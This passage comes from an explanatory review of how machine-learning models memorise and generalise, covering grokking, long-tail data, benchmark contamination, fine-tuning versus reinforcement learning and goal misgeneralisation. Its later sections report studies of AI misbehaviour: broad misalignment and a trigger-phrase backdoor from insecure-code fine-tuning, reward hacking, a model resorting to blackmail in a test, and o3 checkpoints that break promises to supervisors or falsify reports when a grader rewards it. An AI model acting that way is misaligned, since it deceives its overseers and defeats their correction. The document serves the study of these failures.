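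Diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise step by step, show a similar order. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that these models start to produce good new images before they start to copy training images. The training time needed to produce good images stayed constant as the dataset grew, but the time before copying began rose in proportion to the number of training images. Doubling the dataset therefore roughly doubles how long developers can train before copying begins, and a model with the capacity to copy may never do so if they stop in time.

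In grokking, by contrast, long training helps because it gives the rule time to replace the memorised answers. Weight decay probably explains some of the difference. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, and they cite an argument that it favours general circuits because these need smaller weights than memorised answers do. Wang and colleagues used no weight decay, and their larger models shifted from the rule towards memorisation.

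### Why estimates of bits per parameter differ

Morris and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts language models can store and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. Published estimates range from 0.8 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit | Random strings of 64 tokens | 3.83 |
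| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | Random strings of 64 tokens | 3.51 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts | About 2 |
| Song and Ye | One random answer per input | 0.785 |

Song and Ye adapted the method of Morris and colleagues but got less than a quarter of the figure Morris and colleagues reported. Several differences in the set-up could have lowered it. Weight decay keeps pulling the weights away from the values the network has stored, and dropout adds noise that the stored answers have to withstand. Song and Ye's models also had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, so the estimate of 55,000 parameters for the division table is an extrapolation. Finally, the networks of Morris and colleagues stored random strings, which carry 11 bits at each of 64 positions, whereas Song and Ye's had to recognise a whole input to recall a single answer of under 7 bits. Nobody has varied these factors one at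 a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Each figure in the table is the amount a network stored under a particular training procedure, so it depends on both. The choice of figure matters near the threshold. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 12,000 parameters would be enough to memorise half of the division table for 113, instead of 55,000. The choice matters much less for the 8-billion-parameter language model, because its training text is far larger than its capacity by either estimate, 3.6 or 0.8 gigabytes.

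### From arithmetic tables to large models

Modular arithmetic follows one exact rule, and its data contains no errors and fits in a table small enough to list. The networks trained on it go through their examples hundreds or thousands of times. A large language model sees much of its text only once or a few times, and that text mixes grammar, which follows rules, with names and dates, which mostly have to be stored. Such a model has no single moment at which it generalises. It may learn to add long before it learns to translate, and it may never find a rule for some other task. Song and Ye say that defining and measuring a generalisation time for natural data would be a major project in itself.

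The test examples in these experiments also come from the same source as the training examples. Nanda and colleagues could show that their network really adds because they knew the correct algorithm and could look for it in the weights. For most of what a large model does, there is no such algorithm to look for, and researchers have to infer the rule from the model's behaviour on the inputs they try.

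Amir (2026) proves in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* that this limitation is general. In his mathematical model of training, a single run can generalise on one distribution of inputs and fail on another, and observing the course of training is not, in general, enough to determine whether or when generalisation will occur. For example, if the rules x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ give the same outputs on all the training and test data, a sudden jump to 100% on the test set is equally compatible with the model having learned either rule.

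## Whether memorising examples helps or harms performance on new data

In the experiments on modular addition, the network got new sums right only after it had lost its memorised answers. Most tasks are less regular than arithmetic. A model can learn that English past tenses end in "-ed", but it has to memorise exceptions such as "went". Whether memorising an example helps on new data depends on how often similar cases recur and on what the model would have learned instead.

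### Rare cases that appear once

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that the best possible accuracy often requires memorisation. He treats each class as a mixture of kinds. Images of birds, for example, show many species, in close-up, in foliage or in the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare (a "long tail"), so a training set usually contains only one example of many kinds. If the other examples give no clue to the label of such a kind, the model can label it correctly only by memorising its one example.

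Some of these single examples are outliers that will probably never recur. Others belong to kinds that make up about 1 in n cases, where n is the size of the training set, and are likely to appear again. One example is not enough to distinguish the two, so a model that doesn't memorise the outliers also misses the useful examples.

Suppose a classifier is trained on 10,000 images to sort skin lesions into harmless and dangerous. In 1,000 of the images, the kind of lesion appears nowhere else in the training set. Each of these kinds makes up 1 in 10,000 future cases, so together they make up 10%. If patterns in the other images don't help classify these kinds, a model that ignores the single examples has to guess and gets half of those cases wrong. A model that memorises the examples and recognises the same kinds when they recur gets all of those cases right, which raises overall accuracy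 by 5 percentage points.

If the training data also includes 500 freak images, each from a kind that makes up one in a million future cases, memorising them gains only 0.025 points, but the learner has to store them to be sure of getting the 5 points. If 20% of the labels on the single examples are wrong, memorising gets 80% of the matching future cases right instead of 50%, so the gain falls from 5 points to 3. If half the labels are wrong, memorising gains nothing.

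Feldman's theorem generalises this calculation. When the labels are correct, every learning algorithm satisfies

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and the averages are over the possible frequencies. The probability that a kind appears exactly once in n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of the kinds that appear exactly once. A model that mislabels one of these kinds will be wrong on a fraction τ of future inputs, on average.

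Feldman considers 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, with the frequency of each kind proportional to 1 divided by its rank. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and each one that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error. Getting all of them wrong adds about 8 percentage points. Feldman gives a figure of about 7 points for a model that does not fit them well, as expected if it guesses among ten classes and is right a tenth of the time. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, because it has to guess at kinds missing from the training set.

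The argument assumes that the kinds are distinct enough for the model to need an example of each, and that storing one example changes the model's predictions for the rest of its kind, as it does in the nearest-neighbour method. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far theorems of this type apply to typical datasets.

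### Removing the memorised images

Feldman defines memorisation by comparing models trained with and without an example, whereas Morris and colleagues measured it in bits. The example's memorisation score is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. If those probabilities are 90% and 20%, the score is 0.7.

Computing memorisation scores directly would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those that were not. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random,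 so the memorised images contributed slightly more to accuracy than average.

In a more telling test, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image in which memorising the first made the network much more likely to get the second right. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those 888 depended strongly on only one training image. When Feldman and Zhang retrained the network without the training images in these pairs, its accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Its overall accuracy fell by 2.54 percentage points, and 2.38 of those points came from the 888 images. Memorising those training images had helped almost exclusively with the test images that resembled them, as the long-tail argument predicts.

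Some of this benefit would not exist in deployment. The strongest pairs were nearly always near copies or photographs from the same session, which are artefacts of data collection. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker link, and most of those were similar-looking images from different sets.

### Combining memorised items

Feldman's argument covers new cases that resemble a stored one. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, showed that memorised examples can also help with combinations of features that never occurred in training. They proved this for linear regression with more features than examples, where training picks the smallest coefficients among those that best fit the data. In their setup, a few features are common, most are rare, and the output is a weighted sum of the features present.

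When the labels contain no noise, the proof works in two steps:

- Many examples contain only common features, and these determine the common coefficients exactly.
- Most of the other examples contain a single rare feature, whose coefficient is whatever remains after subtracting the common part.

If the output is 5 and the common features contribute 2, the rare feature must contribute 3. If another example similarly shows that a different rare feature contributes 4, the model predicts that the two contribute 7 together, even though it has never seen them in the same example. With noisy labels, each rare feature that appeared once adds an error of roughly the noise variance.

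Zhou and colleagues also trained networks to add up the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each of which had an assigned value from 0 to 9 and appeared only once in training. Each test input contained two of these characters. Some networks were trained without weight decay and memorised the training data, while strong weight decay prevented the others from memorising it.

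| How the network combined the three images | Test loss with memorisation | Test loss without |
|---|---|---|
| Processed each separately, then added the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processed each separately, then applied a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processed each separately, then applied a small network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixed all three from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorisation helped a lot when the architecture kept the images separate, but hardly at all when it mixed them. The test reused the same pictures of the ten characters, so it measured whether the networks could recombine stored items rather than recognise new drawings of them. Strong weight decay can also impair a network in ways other than preventing memorisation. The task is a sum, which suits networks that process the parts separately. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is limited to linear models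 and their experiments to small networks.

### Storing the exceptions to a misleading cue

Zhou and colleagues add that memorisation can hurt when rare features are mislabelled or spuriously correlated with the label. For example, if a training set contains fifty similar harmless moles and one of them is labelled "melanoma", a model can infer the right label from the other forty-nine. Memorising the wrong label doesn't help and may worsen predictions for similar moles.

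A spurious cue does more damage. Suppose dermatologists at one clinic usually place a ruler beside a lesion they suspect, so that the ruler predicts the diagnosis in 980 of 1,000 training images. The target output is +1 for melanoma and −1 for a harmless mole, and a linear model has three types of input:

- The medical sign is faint, with a value of +0.1 for melanoma and −0.1 for a harmless mole.
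- The ruler is conspicuous, with a value of +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent.
- Each training image has one unique detail, with a value of 1 in that image and 0 in all others.

Without the unique details, the model could fit all the images only by ignoring the ruler and giving the medical sign a weight of 10. The unique details also let it fit them by using the ruler and storing the 20 exceptions. If training again picks the fit with the lowest sum of squared weights, the medical sign gets a weight of about 4.4 and the ruler about 0.53, and the unique details make up the difference.

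Both models have zero training error, but they behave differently on new images. For a new melanoma with a ruler, the second model's output is 0.44 + 0.53 (about 0.98 before rounding), so it classifies the image correctly. For a new melanoma without a ruler, the output is 0.44 − 0.53, or −0.09, so the model wrongly classifies it as harmless. The model is right on 98% of new images from the same clinic and wrong on every image where the ruler doesn't match the diagnosis. At a clinic that puts rulers in half of its photographs regardless of diagnosis, it would be right only 50% of the time.

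The model failed because it could memorise the exceptions without learning what they had in common. The outcome also depends on the number of exceptions. With 25 instead of 20, storing them becomes demanding enough that the model relies slightly more on the medical sign than on the ruler, and it gets new exceptions right. A real network's inputs are not so neatly separated, so the example explains how such a failure can arise but not how common it is.

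### Test items in the training data

Memorisation can also make a model's test score overstate its accuracy on new data. Suppose 30% of the items in a test were in the training data. If the model recalls all of their answers but solves only 50% of the new items, it scores 30% + 0.5 × 70%, or 65%. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to that score, because the model was trained on some of the test items.

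Deleting exact copies of test items from the training data is not enough to prevent contamination. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces together a passage from several partly overlapping versions of it. A test question could therefore leak through paraphrases, forum posts and translations that don't match it word for word. The survey also reports evidence that removing duplicates reduces memorisation and improves generalisation. Repeated text is the opposite of Feldman's rare case, since further copies of a passage add no new information.

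Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight openly available code models on 19 benchmarks. They assumed that a model that has memorised a problem will do much worse after a small change that a human would ignore. They paraphrased written instructions, or renamed the variables in a program, in five steps of increasing strength. They collected three answers for each version and used the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps as the sensitivity score.

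StarCoder, a 15-billion-parameter model, scored about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems, whereas most models scored below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. StarCoder's developers had included APPS in its training data, so the method detected a known case of training on a benchmark. But they had also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, and StarCoder's result there did not stand out in the same way.

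Defects4J, a widely used set of real Java bugs that many researchers suspect of contamination, scored only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for the other bug-repair benchmarks. CVEFixes, a set of security patches, scored below 0.1 for every model. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the patterns in these benchmarks. They also suggest that a model may instead have seen so many copies of an item that it can tolerate small changes to it while still relying on memory.

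The method measures a drop in performance, so a model can also score low because it already fails on the original problem. Similarly, a model that calls every program vulnerable will give the same answer however the variables are renamed. A high score may reflect a gap in the model's knowledge instead of memorisation, as Djiré and colleagues note. The scores can therefore give reason to suspect that a benchmark has been memorised, but they can't rule it out.

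### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers adapt a trained language model to a task in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), it learns from its own attempts. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) claimed in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that the two methods differ in how well their results carry over to new situations.

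The experiments tested Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave directions such as "northeast" in training, but had to use directions such as "slightly right" in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time. The table gives the percentage of games won, or of navigation steps correct, under the new rule.

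| Task | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

SFT made the model worse under the new rule every time, and RL made it better. But Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, and this experiment did not measure copying. A model that always counts a jack as 10 has learned a rule that is wrong in the new game. The navigation scores may be near zero because the model kept answering "northeast" when the prompt allowed only "left" or "slightly right", which would make it fail at almost every step however well it understood the route. The experiment also compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RL, because RL needed a model that already produced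 answers in the right format.

Later papers disagree about how general the result is. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL has an advantage in models that handle images and text, but looks for the cause in the training data and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the SFT examples. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat RL with suitable data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning. It adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones that generalise.

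RL and SFT also differed in how much data they used. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, including science questions and planning. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on the same problems did less well, but it had used one correct answer per problem, whereas RL had used eight attempts. When they gave SFT as many correct answers as RL had found, about 39,000, it came close to RL. When they also added about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match RL's total, SFT did about as well as RL. They suggest that wrong answers may still contain useful steps.

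With one answer per problem, training on answers from the RL-trained version of the same model worked better than training on answers from a larger model, and a mixture of the two worked better than either. At the full size, a mixture with 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model outperformed RL. This is strong evidence that training on worked answers does not by itself prevent generalisation. RL was still needed, since it produced the model that wrote most of the answers in that mixture.

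The averages also mask large differences between tasks. When SFT used one answer per problem from the RL-trained model, it beat RL on a planning test, by 58.0 to 50.1, but scored only 19.4 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, where RL scored 45.7. When SFT used answers from the larger model, its exam score was 1.1, well below the untrained starting model's 9.2 and below what guessing should achieve. This suggests that the scoring program could not recognise many of the answers, so part of the apparent failure to generalise may be due to their format.

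Hou and colleagues connect the effect of data size to rare solution methods. They had another language model label the methods in each answer and found 138, a few common and most rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods. On tasks outside mathematics, models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often and solved more questions with them. This resembles Feldman's long tail, with methods in place of kinds of image. But larger datasets also contain more of everything else, so the comparison alone can't show that the rare methods caused the improvement.

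### When there is a trade-off

Some developers limit memorisation, for instance to protect the people whose records are in the training data. Differentially private training does this by guaranteeing that no single example has much influence on the model. Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Feldman and Zhang warn that such methods, and possibly model compression, will reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups, because their members are more likely to be the only example of their kind in the training data.

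Memorisation helps generalisation when the memorised examples are correctly labelled, similar cases appear in new data, and the model could not have inferred the labels from anything else. If the model could have inferred them, there is a trade-off between memorisation and generalisation. For example, melanomas photographed without a ruler are rare in the training set, like the kinds in Feldman's argument, but they share a medical sign with all the other melanomas. A model that memorises them can label them correctly in training without relying on that sign.

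Training error is zero in both situations, so developers can't use it to tell them apart, and an overall score of 98% on held-out images would not worry most of them. A test set of 10,000 images from the same clinic would contain about 200 exceptions to the ruler cue, enough to show that the model gets them all wrong. But someone would first have to suspect that the model relies on the ruler and record which photographs contain one.

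## Experiments that train a model and then change its situation

An experimenter can test whether a skin classifier relies on rulers by training it on photographs in which every melanoma has a ruler beside it and no harmless mole does. The network can learn to identify melanomas by either the lesion or the ruler. The experimenter then shows it a melanoma without a ruler, keeping everything else the same. A network that relies on the ruler should classify this image as harmless, so the output is evidence of which rule it learned. The test can't rule out a third cue that the experimenter left in place, such as pen marks on the skin.

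### Networks with the same test score

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that networks can learn different rules even when nobody plants a misleading cue. They trained groups of networks that differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices in training such as the order of the examples. Within each group, held-out scores were almost identical, but scores varied more on stress tests, such as photographs with added blur or pixelation. For instance, networks that graded eye disease from retinal photographs differed more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training than on images from familiar cameras.

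D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They illustrate the idea with epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people a patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. An invented disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10 and another with β = 0.6 and D = 2 would both grow at about 10% a day, so both fit early case counts equally well. But in the standard model, the first eventually infects about 80% of the population and the second about 31%.

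Choosing the network with the best held-out score doesn't solve this, because the scores are nearly equal. A stress test can separate the networks, but only if the developer thinks of the right one.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) put spurious cues into either 10% or 90% of the training data and compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences between answers. Performance often, but not always, fell at the higher level. No method was the most robust in every case. The preference-based methods sometimes held up better in mathematics, whereas supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with long, complex contexts.

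### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this kind with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. According to Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the agent collected it roughly 95% of the time by the end of training. When the experimenters moved the coin to a random place, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies.

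This is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not in deployment, and pursues it competently. In the new levels, the agent kept its skills and used them to reach the wrong place, whereas an agent that had lost its skills would have fallen into a gap. The difference matters little in a game, but elsewhere an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

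"Get the coin" and "go to the wall" earned the same reward in every training level, much as x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ gave the same answers whenever x₂ was 0, so nothing had gone wrong in training in the usual sense. Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. This remedy is easy to apply if the designer knows which feature of the levels to vary.

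Passing one such test is also weak evidence that a model will pass others. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) split each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five parts that can change: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the environment responds, and how the environment assigns reward. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes the starting state, new colours would change the observations, and weaker gravity would change the environment's response. In their grid-world experiments and in published benchmarks, the ranking of methods depended on which part had changed, and no method came first every time. None of the earlier studies they selected had tested a change in observations or in how actions are carried out.

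### Reasoning steps on unfamiliar problems

Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. If those steps follow a general procedure, they should also work on problems unlike the training examples. This is hard to check on a released model because outsiders rarely know what was in its training text.

For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao, Zhen Tan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on an artificial task. The models transformed short strings of letters by shifting each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet and by rotating the string a fixed number of positions. For example, shifting each letter of ABCD by 13 gives NOPQ, and rotating that by one position gives OPQN. The models learned to write out each intermediate string. Because the researchers knew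 exactly what the models had seen in training, they could change the combination of operations, the string length or the prompt format and know how each test differed from the training data.

The models were right every time on combinations they had seen in training. On new combinations, almost none of their outputs were completely correct, and they also failed on strings of a new length. Because the two operations give the same final string in either order, a model trained on one order could reach the right answer to a problem in the other order by writing the steps it already knew, even though the problem called for different steps. Someone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the model could do the new problem.

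A small amount of fine-tuning on the new combinations quickly restored accuracy. Zhao, Tan and colleagues see this as extending the training distribution instead of teaching the model to reason, but a quick recovery would also be expected if the model had already learned most of what it needed. A bigger limitation is that the model was tiny and had seen only a few combinations of two operations, so its training did little to favour a general way of combining them. The experiment shows that fluent intermediate steps aren't sufficient evidence of a general procedure, but it doesn't establish how well the reasoning of a large model trained on far more varied problems generalises.

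### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) changed the training, rather than the test as in the experiments so far, and looked for effects on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model general questions that weren't about programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as harmful advice or praise for the idea of AI ruling over humans. The original model gave no such answers.

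Two controls help explain the result. In one, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model learned to write similar code but did not become broadly misaligned. So the code alone didn't cause the misalignment, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. In the other, the training answers contained insecure code only if a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The model showed the broad misalignment only when the trigger was present, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would not have seen it.

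In later work on what they call weird generalisation, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues write in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that the model took on a broader nineteenth-century persona and changed its answers to questions unrelated to birds. In another experiment from the same project, the training examples showed only benevolent aims, matching those of the good Terminator in the second film, so filtering them for bad behaviour would have removed nothing. When the prompt set the year to 1984, the date of the first film, the model adopted the villain's aims.

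Reinforcement learning can have similar effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports broad misalignment in Olmo-7b, an open model, after it learned during training to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored (reward hacking).

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated why removing suspect fine-tuning examples often works badly. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning. It sometimes confused dates, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Much of this came from the "teacher" model that had written the fine-tuning answers. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts did not. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the remaining examples pass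 on the behaviour.

These results show that it is hard to predict a model's behaviour by reading its fine-tuning data, but they don't imply that every narrow change has large effects. Even in the insecure-code experiment, most answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, and the size of the effect varied between models.

### Why a small edit can spread

Awasthi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why such changes spread at all. They define spillover as half the average squared change that fine-tuning causes in a model's outputs on some other population of inputs. The basic idea works even for a linear model with two parameters:

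f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂

Suppose a developer wants to raise the output for the single input (1, 1) by 1. Gradient descent from the current parameters makes the smallest sufficient change, which adds 0.5 to each parameter. That also changes other outputs:

| Other input | Distance from (1, 1) | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (10, 0) | 9.1 | 5 |

The output for the most distant input changes most, by five times as much as the developer intended for (1, 1). An edit's effect on another input depends on whether the parameters it changes also affect the output for that input. A smaller update doesn't solve the problem, because halving the change in the parameters halves both the intended and the unintended changes in output.

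For networks, Awasthi and colleagues look at how each output responds to small changes in the parameters. The fine-tuning examples determine a set of directions in which training initially pushes the parameters. Let γ be the smallest typical effect, on the other population, of a step of length 1 in any of these directions. Awasthi and colleagues call γ the tangent-space overlap. Under their assumptions, with outputs on their original scale,

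spillover ≥ c · (γ × ‖r‖ / σ)²

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the change the developer asks for, σ is the most that a step of length 1 can change the outputs on the fine-tuning examples, and c is a constant. For the input (10, 0) in the table, γ is about 7.1, ‖r‖ is 1 and σ is about 1.4, so the expression in brackets is 5, which equals the actual change.

The proof shows that fitting the new answers requires the parameters to move by at least a certain amount. With few examples, nearly all of this movement stays within the directions that the examples determine, so if every such direction affects the other population, some spillover is unavoidable.

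Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models, simple neural networks and a network with one attention layer, the component that transformers use to combine information from different positions. They trained each model on two artificial populations, A and B, then fine-tuned it on a few relabelled examples from A and measured the spillover, meaning the effect on B. Spillover was greater when the two populations had more directions in common. In a separate test, spreading B out increased the spillover, even though B then lay further from the fine-tuning examples. Penalising changes to the parameters kept them closer to their starting values, but considerable spillover remained when the populations shared many directions.

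The theorem is a long way from explaining the insecure-code result. It assumes a squared-error loss, few examples and a network that stays close to its starting point. It also becomes weaker as the number of examples grows, because γ depends on the direction with the least effect. If one direction leaves the other population untouched, γ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Awasthi and colleagues say that more detailed experiments are needed to confirm the explanation for real language models. The theory also concerns only the amount of change. It would apply equally to a model that became kinder after learning to write secure code, so it can't explain why the changed answers were malicious.

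### Two copies with opposite information about the grader

During reinforcement learning, a program or model called the grader scores answers, normally rewarding the behaviour the developers intend. A model might learn either to do what the developers intend or to do whatever the grader rewards, and both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader is accurate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a July post on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a way to distinguish between the two. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where a belief is information that the model acts on. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give the full account in their paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

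The simplest way to tell a model what the grader prefers is to put it in the prompt, and this can change the model's answer. One late training checkpoint, asked for a random odd number, answered 4 after reading a stray block of data that described a grader rewarding even numbers. But models may disbelieve a claim in the prompt or recognise the set-up as a test, so Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, all set in a world where the claim was true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how models responded, because a model could simply have imitated any behaviour they described.

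Teaching a model a single fact about the grader proved ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain style of code and then adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model:

- One copy learned that the grader prefers feature f and that another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers its opposite.
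- The other copy learned the reverse.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the other authority, and zero for one that gives both equal weight.

The experiment tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted only capabilities and included no safety training. The features were stylistic, such as whether Python code used single or double quotation marks. Besides the grader, the authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests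 and mixed on the other two.

They then studied honesty instead of style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

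In each case, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. At the late checkpoint, the copy whose grader rewarded finishing broke its promise far more often, even though it had also learned that the leadership demanded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded dishonesty did not make an honest model lie. The large change was in the other copy, which became honest when the grader rewarded honesty. That is still worrying, since it suggests that the honesty depended on the grader.

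To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The average grader gap for one style feature rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

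A large gap may still have causes other than reward-seeking. The documents about the grader might be more memorable than those about the leadership, although Højmark and colleagues matched their length and variety. A more capable checkpoint might also absorb documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none explained the trend, but they can't rule out differences between the documents that they didn't think of. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not replicate. One failure in a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does count against assuming that all such training produces reward-seeking.

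### From safe training to dangerous situations

These experiments bear on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) argues that developers can't train a powerful system by letting it attempt a catastrophe and then penalising it. They have to train it in situations where mistakes are survivable, and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to situations where they aren't. Yudkowsky regards this change in situation as a large distribution shift. A system may face some temptations only once it could act on them. For example, a system that can't overpower its operators never has to choose whether to do so.

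He adds two reasons to expect failure. First, training a system hard on some objective doesn't ensure that it will pursue that objective elsewhere. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, for example, but humans invented contraception. Second, he expects capabilities to generalise further than good aims, because evidence from the world corrects a system's wrong predictions but not its wrong goals.

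Some critics reply that this ignores what training favours. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the point in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), against the related argument that most goals compatible with good behaviour in training are bad ones. By the same reasoning, they note, neural networks would almost never generalise, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on the test data than succeed on both. Networks do generalise, so counting possible functions is a poor guide to which one training will find.

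That is a good objection to the counting argument, but it needs evidence about which rule training favours when several earn the same reward. Success on held-out data shows only that training favours rules that work on the training distribution. In CoinRun, going to the coin and going to the wall both worked on that distribution, and training favoured going to the wall.

Some of that evidence is encouraging. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health, including on deception and reward hacking. Good behaviour can therefore spread as widely as the bad behaviour in the insecure-code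 experiment. But a model that had learned to please graders might also improve on these benchmarks, so they can't establish whether the model acquired the traits themselves.

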